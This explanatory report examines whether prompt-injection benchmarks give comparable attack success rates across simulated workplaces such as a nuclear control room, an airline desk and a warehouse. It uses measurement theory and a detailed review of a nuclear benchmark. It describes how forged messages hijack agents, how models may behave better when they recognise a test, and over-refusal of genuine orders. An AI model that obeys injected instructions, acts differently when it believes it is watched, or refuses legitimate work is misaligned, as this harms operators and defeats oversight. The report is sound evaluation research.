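# Does the Domain Setting of an AI Safety Benchmark Change What It Measures?

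## What a safety benchmark's setting consists of, and why it might matter

A safety benchmark is a standardised test for comparing how AI models behave when a task carries some danger, or when someone tries to turn a model against the people it works for. Many place the model in an invented workplace, such as a bank, a hospital, a cockpit or the control room of a nuclear power plant. The researchers write the model a job description, connect it to simulated equipment, attack it, and count how often the attack works. Readers then tend to treat the count as if it measured how easily the model can be manipulated in any setting.

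That reading might be right, but much of the count might also depend on the simulated workplace, so that a model that ignores a forged order in a reactor would obey the same order in a warehouse. A test's *domain setting* is the subject matter in which researchers stage it, including the roles, vocabulary and equipment. The question is whether a model behaves the same way under attack in different domain settings.

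### Agents, injections and attack success rates

The models in these tests work as agents. In this report, an *agent* is a language model that acts through tools over several steps. It might open a mailbox, look up a record, change a setting and then check the result. A chatbot that only answers in text is not an agent. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the term more broadly in its glossary of attacks on machine learning, as any software that takes self-directed actions towards a goal somebody else has set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, adds that agents work with little or no human oversight, which leaves people less chance to step in before a mistake does harm.

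A *prompt injection* is an attack that places instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, a file or a message. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces agents' vulnerability to an old problem in computer security, which is that some systems don't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. A language model receives all its input as one sequence of text. The *system prompt* (standing instructions from whoever built the application) usually comes first, followed by the user's request and then any email or document the agent has just opened. Nothing in this arrangement stops the model from treating text in the email as an instruction.

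Developers try to teach models the difference. OpenAI (2025) lists instructions hidden in a website among the ways a third party can mislead its assistant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that assigns each instruction an authority level. In its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not commands.

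An injection can be a false statement of fact as well as a command. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) counts planted content as an attack when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. In its example, a buyer in a refund dispute submits evidence for a larger refund than the platform's order record allows. If the task were only to report the buyer's reason for wanting a refund, a false reason would be misinformation rather than an attack, because the buyer is the proper source for it. Authority therefore depends on the source's role, the context and the task, all of which can change with the setting.

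To stage a scenario, researchers give the agent a legitimate task, such as working through the morning's messages, and plant an attack in something it has to read on the way. In CAISI's version the attack pushes the agent towards a second, malicious task, and the agent counts as hijacked if it completes that task. The *attack success rate* is then a simple fraction:

attack success rate = (attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted) ÷ (all attempts)

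Each benchmark sets its own criterion for whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also met conditions for concealing it. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a nuclear control room and counts an attack only when the plant loses a critical safety function. If an operator agent switches off an alarm without further consequence, that does not count as a successful attack, though it might in another benchmark.

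The attack success rate also does not reflect whether the user could notice the attack from the agent's final response, as *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) points out. It counts every success equally, whether the agent sends a harmless email to a stranger or hands over a mass of private files. And a low rate does not show that the agent did its job. An agent that halts at the first odd message can have a rate of zero and be useless, a failure called *over-refusal*, and halting can even be the attacker's goal. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, therefore distinguishes agents that reject the injection and carry on with useful work from agents that refuse the legitimate task.

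### One forged message in three workplaces

Suppose an agent can switch off an alarm, and someone posing as a manager sends it a message telling it to do so.

In a nuclear control room, the agent is one of several operators, and the alarm warns of falling coolant pressure. At an airline operations desk, the agent helps the dispatchers who plan flights, and the alarm warns that a flight is about to leave with less fuel than the rules require. In a warehouse, the agent looks after the refrigeration, and the alarm goes off when the cold store gets too warm for the frozen peas.

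The trick is the same each time: a stranger borrows a manager's name. Nearly everything around the trick is different.

| Feature | Nuclear control room | Airline operations desk | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject vocabulary | reactor, coolant, emergency | flight plan, reserve fuel, diversion | pallet, cold store, delivery slot |
| Stakes | release of radiation | loss of an aircraft | spoiled food |
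| Agent's role | one operator in a team with ranks | assistant to human dispatchers | sole supervisor at night |
| Written procedures | long and strict; nobody may silence certain alarms | strict; exceptions need a second signature | a page of notes |
| Tools | plant controls behind an approval step | flight-planning software | thermostat, alarm panel, email |
| Channel framing | "treat outside messages as unverified" | staff accounts trusted, others not | no guidance |
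| Attack surface | internal message system | attached document | email |

A researcher who ran the three versions and compared the scores would be comparing all seven rows at once.

*Stakes* means how much harm would follow, within the scenario, if the agent acted wrongly. A scenario's vocabulary usually matches its stakes, but it doesn't have to. A forged message about the freezer alarm in a nuclear plant's staff canteen could be full of frightening words even though only food was at risk. Some cold stores run on ammonia, which is poisonous, and have leak alarms to keep people alive. A forged message about one of those alarms would read like routine warehouse business, but acting on it could kill someone.

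*Channel framing* is what somebody has told the agent about how far to trust the source of a message. Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, compares this information to an envelope because the receiving agent has to judge from the outside of a message who sent it and how much authority to grant. The information is mostly ordinary language with no cryptographic proof, and an attacker can forge it. In the table, the nuclear agent gets a warning that the warehouse agent does not. If the nuclear agent does better, the warning may explain the whole difference, and the nuclear setting none of it.

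*Attack surface* is the technical route by which the attack text reaches the agent. An attacker only needs to put text somewhere the agent will look, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents, database records and the responses of other software as possible places. Attack surface can vary independently of subject matter. The competition paper distinguishes agents that call tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer, and a single warehouse could easily use all three.

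Roles, procedures and tools matter because they help determine the right response, so two scenarios containing the same forged message may test different skills. In the warehouse, a real manager may be entitled to silence the alarm, perhaps because an engineer is defrosting the unit, and an agent that refused the real manager would be over-refusing. The warehouse version therefore tests whether the agent can catch a false claim of authority, or at least checks it. In the nuclear control room, the rules may forbid everyone, including the real plant manager, to switch off the alarm. An agent can then pass by looking up the procedure, without working out who sent the message.

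### Three possible answers

Suppose researchers ran the three versions on one model and got three attack success rates. What should they expect to see?

Perhaps **the setting is irrelevant and results transfer**. If the weakness is a failure to separate instructions from data, it should appear in every workplace, and a model that has learned to require proof before it acts on a claimed identity should require it everywhere. The three rates would then agree, apart from chance, and a model that beat a rival in the control room would also beat it in the warehouse. Moving the alarm to the canteen freezer or the ammonia pipes would not change the results. This is called measurement invariance, which means that equally robust models get equal expected scores whatever the setting. The claim concerns only subject matter and stakes, so a warning in the system prompt could still have an effect. It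 is most plausible when the scenarios share their procedures and channel framing.

Or perhaps **the setting matters, and ought to**. A sensible employee double-checks an order to silence a reactor alarm but may not double-check one about a warehouse's peas. Under a similar rule in Anthropic's constitution, businesses that deploy Claude get less benefit of the doubt the more harmful their instructions could be. Those businesses have some standing to give instructions and a forger has none, but the same reasoning seems to apply because the agent cannot yet tell the forger from the manager when the message arrives. If so, the attack success rate should be low in the control room and at the airline desk, and higher in the warehouse.

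If the agent is responding to the harm at stake, we should also expect it to be less cautious about the canteen freezer than about the ammonia alarm, whatever the surrounding vocabulary. The extra caution should take the form of checking, so the agent should carry out a genuine order once somebody has confirmed it, provided the rules allow the order. A benchmark designer would have no reason to remove this difference between settings, because a good agent adjusts its care to the danger.

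**The setting could also distort the score** if the model reacts to something that has no bearing on how well it resists manipulation. This could happen in several ways, which don't all predict the same results.

- *Alarming words.* The model may refuse because "reactor" and "emergency" are in the text. The control room would again show the lowest attack success rate, but the agent would also balk at the canteen freezer, turn down genuine orders that it ought to carry out, and switch off the ammonia alarm without a second look.
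- *Uneven safety training.* The developer may have trained the model on many examples of fraud at banks and few of anything at airlines. Then the rates follow the training data. Any of the three workplaces could come out worst, and the order could differ from one developer's model to the next.
- *Signs of a test.* *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) separates what a model represents internally about being evaluated from what it says or does about it, so a model could recognise a test and never mention it. Hardly anyone puts a language model in charge of a reactor, so the control room may look staged in a way that a warehouse doesn't. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would then do best in the control room. The reverse is conceivable as well: a model that takes the plant for make-believe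 might switch off the alarm because nothing real depends on it.

These answers can each be partly true of the same model. They are hard to separate because proper caution, alarming words and test recognition can all produce the same three numbers, low in the control room and high in the warehouse. Those numbers alone therefore can't distinguish a careful agent from one that just reacts to alarming words. Separating the explanations requires versions like the canteen freezer and the ammonia alarm, plus some genuine orders, because the explanations predict different results for them.

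### Deciding on a borrowed score

Someone at the warehouse company has to decide whether to let an agent control the refrigeration. A safety score from a warehouse would be ideal, but quite possibly there isn't one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that 25 disclose no internal safety results and 23 have no information on third-party testing. The company may have to rely on a score from whatever setting a benchmark's designers chose.

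A rough formula shows where the borrowed number goes:

expected harm per year = *N* × *p* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attacks that reach the agent in a year, *p* is the chance that each one succeeds, and *h* is the harm each success does. The company can estimate *N* and *h* from its own business, but it takes *p* from the benchmark. In an invented example, if 500 forged messages arrive in a year and the published rate from a simulated control room is 2 per cent, the company should expect ten successes. If the same agent's true rate in a warehouse is 20 per cent, the company will get about a hundred.

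If results transfer between settings, the company can use the 2 per cent figure. If the agent is appropriately more careful when more is at risk, 2 per cent is too low for a warehouse. The company would at least know the direction of the error, and could respond by, for example, truthfully telling the agent what depends on the alarm. An airline that used a warehouse score would overestimate its risk, which is the safer error.

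There is no such rule of thumb for distortion. If alarming words produced the 2 per cent, the figure is too low for the warehouse, and explaining the stakes to the agent may not help unless the explanation happens to include the right alarming words. If uneven training produced it, the figure could be too high or too low, by a different amount for each model, so a company choosing between two agents might pick the weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "evaluation gap" for the general problem that pre-deployment test results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Test recognition would create that gap even without a change of subject. If the agent resisted the forged message because it recognised a test, the operators of an actual nuclear plant could not rely on the nuclear score either.

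## What measurement theory requires before scores can be compared across settings

The warehouse company wants to know whether a score from one place means the same thing in another. Psychologists face the same question when they test people, and psychometrics, their theory of measurement, has exact terms for it. A *construct* is the property a test's designer wants to measure, such as mathematical knowledge or resistance to manipulation. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the designer has to infer it from answers or actions. That inference can be wrong even when the answers or actions are recorded perfectly.

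Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. On this view, whether a nuclear benchmark is valid depends on the claim someone bases on its score. The score may support the claim that a model lost the simulated plant in 2 per cent of attacks, but not that the model is hard to manipulate.

Messick described two main ways a test score can be misleading. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test is too narrow to cover an important part of the construct, as a benchmark set in a single workplace might be. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, something other than the construct raises or lowers scores. A history exam written in difficult prose gives weak readers marks that are too low for their knowledge of history, while stray clues in the questions can give other people marks that are too high.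 Similarly, an agent may score too low on a safety benchmark because it can't follow a reactor manual, or too high because it refuses anything containing the word "reactor".

Messick was particularly worried about realistic simulations, because people use contextual clues to cope with a complicated scene, and some of those clues have nothing to do with the construct. Messick also admitted that people often disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Skill in explaining mathematics might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belong in a test of some broader mathematical ability. The same question arises when an agent checks orders about reactors more carefully than orders about peas. The extra care is irrelevant variance if the construct is the ability to spot a forged order, but it is part of the construct if that is good judgement about when to check. The designer can't settle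 this with statistics, so they have to choose a construct before looking at the results.

### Telling the trait from the method

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, described every test as a "trait-method unit", meaning a trait combined with a particular procedure for measuring it. The procedure can easily influence scores more than the trait does. Campbell and Fiske reprinted results from a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty and other traits through ratings by other pupils and through a word-association test. The pupils' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74 (1 is a perfect correlation, 0 is none), but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with the courtesy scores from the word-association test. Perhaps the pupils were mostly rating how much they liked each other.

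Campbell and Fiske concluded that researchers need more than one trait and more than one method to separate the effects of trait and method. In the forged message test, the domain setting is the method, so researchers need at least two settings, as well as a second trait, such as willingness to carry out genuine orders. If an agent refuses both forged and genuine orders in the control room but accepts both in the warehouse, then the control room setting is making it refuse orders in general.

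Test designers also check individual questions for *differential item functioning*, which occurs when people from one group get a question right more often than equally able people from another group. Zumbo (2007), in *Three Generations of DIF Analyses*, treats this as a matter of measurement invariance and separates two causes. The groups may truly differ in the ability that the question measures, which is *item impact*, or they may be responding to some irrelevant feature of the question, which is *item bias*. Zumbo adds that the irrelevant feature may lie in the testing situation instead of the question. Similarly, a model's score could change when a safety benchmark is set in a reactor because the setting warrants more caution, which resembles item impact, or because the model reacts to the word "reactor", which resembles item bias.

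Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied these methods to the results of 81 models on 398 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that forms part of a public safety leaderboard. After matching 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on their estimated tendency to refuse, they still found 13 requests on which the two developers' models differed. When they scored direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text separately, and matched the models within each type, only one of these differences remained. Much of the apparent gap between developers may therefore have come from combining different behaviours into a single score, although matching on the narrower scores could also have hidden real differences.

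In the same audit, a single refusal scale predicted held-out responses worse than separate scales for HarmBench's seven harm domains, which include cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm. Except for copyright, models' standings in different domains generally correlated at about 0.65 to 0.85. So a model that refuses to help with chemical weapons will usually refuse to help with cybercrime too, but one score predicts the other imperfectly. HarmBench tests how models answer requests, not how agents respond to attacks, so the correlations for forged messages could be higher or lower.

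There is also little reason to assume that a benchmark works the same way for every model. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving language models tests written for people, points out that developers fine-tune their models to different degrees on different data. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examines whether a question's difficulty, estimated in one language, holds in another, which is a close parallel to a change of workplace. According to the paper, there was no known earlier systematic test of language-model benchmarks for invariance across languages.

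*External validity*, a broader idea, is the degree to which a result from a staged test holds in real use or in other settings. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) contrasted it with internal validity, which concerns whether the treatment made a difference in that particular experiment. A benchmark could be invariant across every simulated workplace and still lack external validity, because models might behave differently in real ones.

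### What benchmark designers usually check

Few designers of language-model benchmarks report the evidence that measurement theory requires. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both a benchmark and language models. An automated screen cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 and coded each for what its benchmark measured, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its authors claimed.

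About 78 per cent of the papers defined the thing they measured, but the reviewers classed 47.8 per cent of those definitions as contested, giving "harmlessness", a common target of alignment benchmarks, as one example. The reviewers found that 53.4 per cent of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, 31.2 per cent compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so practice in the newest agent benchmarks may be better or worse.

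Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test items leaking into training data, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Several of these recommendations apply directly to settings. Measuring only the phenomenon includes controlling for unrelated skills, such as reading a plant manual. The error analysis should check whether failures correlate with anything other than the phenomenon. Using statistics to compare models includes justifying the sample size, which is demanding.

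### Invariance, shifts and interactions

Let *m* stand for the model, *a* for the attack and *d* for the domain setting, and let *p*(*m*, *a*, *d*) be the probability that the attack succeeds. Measurement invariance is then the condition that

*p*(*m*, *a*, *d*) = *p*(*m*, *a*, *d′*) for every model, every attack and every pair of settings *d* and *d′*.

In other words, someone who already knows the model and the attack can't improve their prediction by learning the setting.

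Invariance can fail in two ways with quite different consequences. They are easiest to see on the scale of *log-odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 25 per cent chance has odds of 1 to 3, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A simple model of attack success is

log-odds of success = *v*(*m*) + *s*(*a*) + *δ*(*d*) + *γ*(*m*, *d*)

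where *v* is the model's general vulnerability and *s* is the strength of the attack. The term *δ* is the effect a setting has on all models alike, and *γ* is whatever extra effect it has on one model in particular. Invariance requires both *δ* and *γ* to be zero everywhere. If only *γ* is zero, there is a **uniform shift**: every model becomes more careful in the control room by the same amount, and their ranking stays as it was. If *γ* is not zero, there is an **interaction**: the setting affects some models more than others, and if the effect is big enough the ranking changes.

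(The equation leaves out the possibility that a setting suits one attack better than another. A forged message from a safety inspector may be more convincing at a reactor than at a cold store.)

Here are invented attack success rates for two models, A and B, first with a uniform shift and then with an interaction.

| Case | Model | Control room | Warehouse | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
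|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift | A | 10% | 25% | +15 | +1.10 |
| Uniform shift | B | 25% | 50% | +25 | +1.10 |
| Interaction | A | 10% | 50% | +40 | +2.20 |
| Interaction | B | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the move to the warehouse triples the odds for both models, from 1:9 to 1:3 for model A and from 1:3 to 1:1 for model B. Both therefore shift by the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10, in log-odds. In percentage points the same change looks like an interaction, because B rose by 25 and A by only 15. Equal changes in percentage points can also be unequal in log-odds. A rise from 10 to 20 per cent is a shift of 0.81, while a rise from 40 to 50 per cent is a shift of 0.41.

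So a claim that "the setting affects model B more" may depend on the choice of scale. A change in the models' ranking doesn't depend on it, because the higher of two probabilities always has the higher log-odds. In the second case, A is safer than B in the control room and more dangerous than B in the warehouse, whichever scale the researchers use.

Log-odds are convenient because a rate can't fall below zero, so a model at 3 per cent can't improve by ten percentage points. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies a statistical model of this family to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. Expected harm, however, depends on the probability itself, so even a uniform shift in log-odds will make a rate measured in one setting wrong for another. A company that only wants to choose between A and B can rely on the control-room ranking in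 the first case, but in the second it would choose A and suffer twice as many successful attacks as it would have with B.

### The domain-swap experiment

Comparing published scores from a nuclear and a banking benchmark can't show whether the setting changes what is measured, because much else is likely to differ too. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) avoided such comparisons wherever differences in protocol changed the quantity being estimated. Researchers instead need a *domain swap*, in which they write one attack and one task in several settings and keep everything else the same, including the number of steps, the tools, the approval rules, the channel framing and the place where the forged message appears. Each version is then a *matched control* for the others, because only the setting differs.

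*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) can build such versions, though it was designed to study how agents learn rather than how they resist attack. It generates simulated environments in three layers. The bottom layer holds the rules, the middle layer controls what the agent can see, and the top layer, the "skin", presents that information as text or images. The same rules can therefore appear under different skins. In eight of the 36 test environments, the wording was deliberately misleading. Poison might restore health and water reduce it, for example, so an agent could succeed only by learning from results.

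Simply moving a test to a new setting would still change its vocabulary and stakes together, so researchers have to vary them separately. Each setting needs a high-stakes version and a low-stakes control, such as alarms for the coolant and the canteen freezer in the nuclear plant, and for ammonia and frozen peas in the warehouse. Suppose the attack succeeds 5 per cent of the time on both dangerous alarms and 20 per cent of the time on both harmless ones. The effect of stakes is then 15 percentage points and the effect of vocabulary is zero. If the rates are instead 5 per cent for both nuclear alarms and 20 per cent for both warehouse alarms, vocabulary accounts for the whole difference.

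To catch over-refusal, every attack also needs a paired legitimate task in which the order is genuine and the agent can confirm it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that scored higher on two existing tests of refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on answering harmless requests that merely look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

The researchers should also check for evaluation awareness in each setting. They should use several wordings of each scenario, so that they don't mistake the effect of one phrase for an effect of the setting, and run each wording many times, because an agent's responses can vary between runs.

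Finally, the scoring rule must not depend on the setting. A program can check whether the alarm is off at the end of a run without using the scenario's text. Many benchmarks instead use a second language model as a judge, whose input would include words like "reactor" and "emergency", and these could affect its verdict. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, showed that such verdicts can change with the wording of the judge's instructions. Zhang wrote twelve sets of instructions around one definition of harm and had a single judge model use each set to classify the same answers from six models to 400 HarmBench requests. For the model DeepSeek V3, the measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent, a difference of 24.2 points. Even between instructions with the same structure and framing, rewording changed the rate by up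 to 20.1 points.

GPT-4.1's rate, by contrast, moved by only 2.1 points. Because the wording affected some models much more than others, several models in the middle of the ranking changed places. The judge alone caused this interaction between wording and model. Researchers who gave their judge one set of instructions for nuclear transcripts and another for warehouse transcripts could therefore conclude that the setting changes the ranking of models, even if the agents behaved the same in both.

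Most of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text, where the harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. Zhang had no human verdicts to show which of the judge's instructions were right, and did not test whether a judge grows stricter when the subject is nuclear. The result therefore supports using a simple check of the alarm instead of a judge where that is enough, and otherwise keeping the judge's instructions fixed and comparing its verdicts with people's in every setting.

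Matching the settings this closely makes them less realistic. Campbell and Stanley observed that features which strengthen internal validity often weaken external validity. Most warehouses, for example, don't have a reactor's approval rules. The domain swap would show the effect of vocabulary and stakes alone, but a real warehouse has its own procedures and tools, so the attack success rate there could still be different.

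### How many runs it takes

Suppose the true attack success rate is 10 per cent in one setting and 15 per cent in another. How many runs would reveal the difference? The usual standard is a test at the 5 per cent level, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when the rates are really equal, with 80 per cent *power*, which means it detects a real difference of the stated size four times in five. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with average *p̄*, the number of runs per setting is

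*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Rates of 0.10 and 0.15 average 0.125, so the formula gives (0.9167 + 0.3925)² ÷ 0.05², or about 686 runs per setting. Testing one model in two settings therefore takes 1,372 runs, not counting runs on legitimate tasks. Smaller differences require many more runs. Telling 10 per cent from 12.5 per cent takes about 2,500 per setting.

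These runs have to be independent, and 686 repeats of one forged message are not independent evidence about forged messages in general. Suppose the researchers write 49 messages and run each one 14 times. If outcomes for the same message correlate at only 0.1, the 686 runs carry about as much information as 298 independent ones. Using the same 49 messages in both settings recovers some of the lost information, because a message that is persuasive in one setting is likely to be persuasive in the other.

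An interaction is harder to detect than a shift because it is a difference between two differences. Researchers must estimate four rates (two models in two settings), and each estimate adds random error. Suppose model A goes from 10 to 15 per cent while model B stays at 10. Detecting that five-point interaction with the same power takes about 1,250 runs in each of the four cells, or 5,000 in all, compared with 1,372 for the simple shift. Interactions are also often smaller than the shifts they modify. If B rises to 12.5 per cent, the interaction is only 2.5 points, and the experiment needs about 21,000 runs in total.

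Small experiments often miss real differences between settings, so a non-significant result does not show that the setting has no effect. With 100 runs per setting, a test would miss the difference between true rates of 10 and 15 per cent about four times in five. If those runs produced 10 and 15 successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +14 percentage points. That result is compatible with no difference, but also with a rate in the second setting more than twice that in the first.

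To support a claim of equality, researchers need an *equivalence test*. They state in advance the largest difference they would regard as negligible, then show that the plausible differences all fall within that margin. If both true rates are 10 per cent and the margin is five points, an 80 per cent chance of success requires about 620 runs per setting. A margin of two points requires about 3,900.

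## Simulations set in a single high-stakes domain

A domain swap takes hundreds of runs in at least two settings. Many benchmark designers instead simulate one dangerous workplace in detail and study how agents fail there. Lee and colleagues' NRT-Bench, which simulates a nuclear control room, is a particularly detailed example. They ran two experiments in that control room, and the difference in results shows how much a score can change even when the setting stays the same.

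### Inside the control room

Lee and colleagues chose a nuclear plant because they wanted a workplace with decades of published operating practice to copy, including specialised teams, ranks of authority, rules that require two people for some actions, and written procedures. They also wanted a measure of harm that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and the nuclear industry has one in its *critical safety functions*, a short list of things a plant must keep doing to stay safe. NRT-Bench uses six: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, carrying that heat away from the reactor, keeping the coolant system intact, keeping the containment building intact, and keeping radioactivity under control. They did not choose the setting to find out whether it changes a model's behaviour.

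The plant is a program that tracks 14 quantities, such as coolant pressure and temperature, and updates them by fixed rules. At every step it marks each safety function as intact, degraded or lost. A run ends as soon as a function is lost, and the log records which message caused the loss.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) had nine models play the controller in the transcript of one real flight. It scored their replies by similarity to the human controller's and also had a language model judge them. Neither score shows whether two aircraft would have stayed a safe distance apart.

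Five agents operate the nuclear plant, and in each run one language model plays all five. The senior reactor operator has the final say. Two operators look after the reactor side and the turbine side, a field operator does small jobs around the plant, and a safety advisor reviews the others' decisions.

The attacker can reach the operators through four channels, each representing a different kind of attacker: an outsider who sends official-looking notices, someone posing as a manager or maintenance worker, a compromised supplier, and a compromised AI assistant that the operators may consult. A session lasts up to ten turns. On each turn, the attacker sends one message, the operators read it and discuss what to do, and software checks any action they propose. The attacker then gets a short summary that includes whether the message got through, who reacted, and whether it disturbed a safety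 function. The attacker can use this summary to plan the next message.

The software check makes the scores harder to interpret. It determines how much authority an action needs from the type of action, the equipment and the state of the plant, regardless of what anyone says about the action. It always refuses some actions, such as silencing the alarm for an emergency reactor shutdown. Higher-impact actions need approval from a simple program that stands in for a human supervisor. A forged order may therefore fail because the agents recognized it as forged or because the software stopped them, so the attack success rate measures the agents and software together. The rate wouldn't apply to a warehouse without such software, even if its agent behaved exactly as it had in the control room.

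### Fresh attacks and replayed attacks

In the first experiment, another language model wrote new attacks for each session and adapted them during the session. Lee and colleagues ran 574 valid sessions against each of two models. The attacks succeeded in 23.7 per cent of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini (95 per cent confidence interval 20.4 to 27.3) and 37.5 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5 (33.7 to 41.4). The intervals don't overlap, but they are probably a little too narrow, because they treat the sessions as independent although the attacker kept returning to the same strategies. Still, a gap of almost 14 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

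The difference between the two models could partly be due to chance, however, because an attacker that writes new messages each time may attack one model more effectively than the other. Lee and colleagues therefore also replayed 149 recorded sessions, message for message, against both models and two more, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5 35B. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost the plant in 8.7 per cent of these sessions, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5 in 11.4 per cent, and Gemma 4 in 12.1 per cent. The scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini were both lower than before, and their order was reversed.

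The evidence that the two models changed places is weak. GPT-5.4-mini lost 17 sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 13, a difference that could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that GPT-5.4-mini's lead disappeared, because the replay results would be surprising if it were really as far ahead as in the first experiment.

Recorded messages can't adapt to the target model, which probably explains part of the general drop. The selection of sessions may explain more of it. Lee and colleagues kept only sessions in which the attacker sent at least three messages. A session ends when the attack succeeds, so this rule excluded every attack that worked within one or two messages. They report that almost all successes come within the first three turns. The selection also left out one of the first experiment's eight configurations entirely, the one in which GPT-5.4-mini did best. Without that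 configuration, the gap between the models in the first experiment would have been about 10 points instead of 14.

Claude Haiku 4.5's attack success rate fell from 37.5 to 8.7 per cent between the two experiments, although both were set in the same reactor. If a different team had run the second experiment in a warehouse, readers would probably have attributed the drop of almost 29 points and the new ranking to the change of setting. A difference between two benchmarks should be attributed to their settings only if it is larger than what a change of procedure can produce within one of them. Alternatively, researchers can keep the procedure fixed, as in a domain swap.

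None of the 149 replayed sessions defeated all four models, but 50 defeated at least one, and 37 of those defeated exactly one. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' weaknesses hardly overlap. They add that a panel of all four models, each with a veto, could in the best case have stopped all 50 attacks.

The evidence that the models have separate weaknesses is less strong than it appears. If each model failed at random at its own overall rate, at least one model would fail in about 55 of the 149 sessions, and all four would fail in almost none (0.02 on average). The actual counts are close to these. Each model went through each session only once, so it might fail in quite different sessions on a second run. In that case, four copies of one model might make nearly as good a panel as four different models. Running the same model repeatedly would show whether it tends to fail in the same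 sessions.

### Normal operation and an accident

The first experiment combined three choices to make eight configurations. The ten optional guardrails were all on or all off, the safety advisor was present or absent, and the plant was running normally or having an accident. In the accident, a small leak opens in the coolant system soon after the start, sets off a series of alarms and before long degrades a safety function. The operators are supposed to follow an emergency procedure and authorise a coolant injection.

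Here are the attack success rates, with about 72 sessions behind each figure except the averages:

| Guardrails | Safety advisor | GPT-5.4-mini, normal | GPT-5.4-mini, accident | Claude Haiku 4.5, normal | Claude Haiku 4.5, accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Present | 18.1% | 40.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Off | Absent | 26.4% | 23.6% | 38.2% | 40.8% |
| On | Present | 1.4% | 29.2% | 43.1% | 33.3% |
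| On | Absent | 20.8% | 29.2% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Average | | 16.7% | 30.6% | 37.0% | 38.0% |

On average, attacks succeeded nearly twice as often during the accident against GPT-5.4-mini, and about equally often against Claude Haiku 4.5. If danger made the models more careful, both rates should have fallen. The results varied, though, with GPT-5.4-mini's rate rising by 28 points in one row and falling by 3 in another. With 72 sessions, a rate near 30 per cent is also uncertain by about ten points either way. Lee and colleagues claim no general pattern because they tested only two of the benchmark's four scenarios.

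This is the closest the study comes to varying the stakes, but it isn't very close, because the worst outcome in both columns is the loss of a safety function at a nuclear plant. The accident changes how close the plant already is to that outcome. During a leak, an attacker may succeed just by delaying or confusing the operators, but in normal operation the attacker has to get them to break something that works. To separate the models' caution from the plant's fragility, researchers would need to know how often the same team loses a safety function in an accident with no attacker.

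The table also gives mixed evidence on whether a defence works equally well for every model. With the guardrails on and the plant running normally, adding the safety advisor cut GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 20.8 to 1.4 per cent but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 33.3 to 43.1 per cent. In the logs, Claude Haiku 4.5 as the advisor approved many requests from impostors that GPT-5.4-mini vetoed, which may explain the difference. But Haiku's increase is small enough to be chance, and averaged over all four pairings, the advisor lowered both models' rates by about three percentage points.

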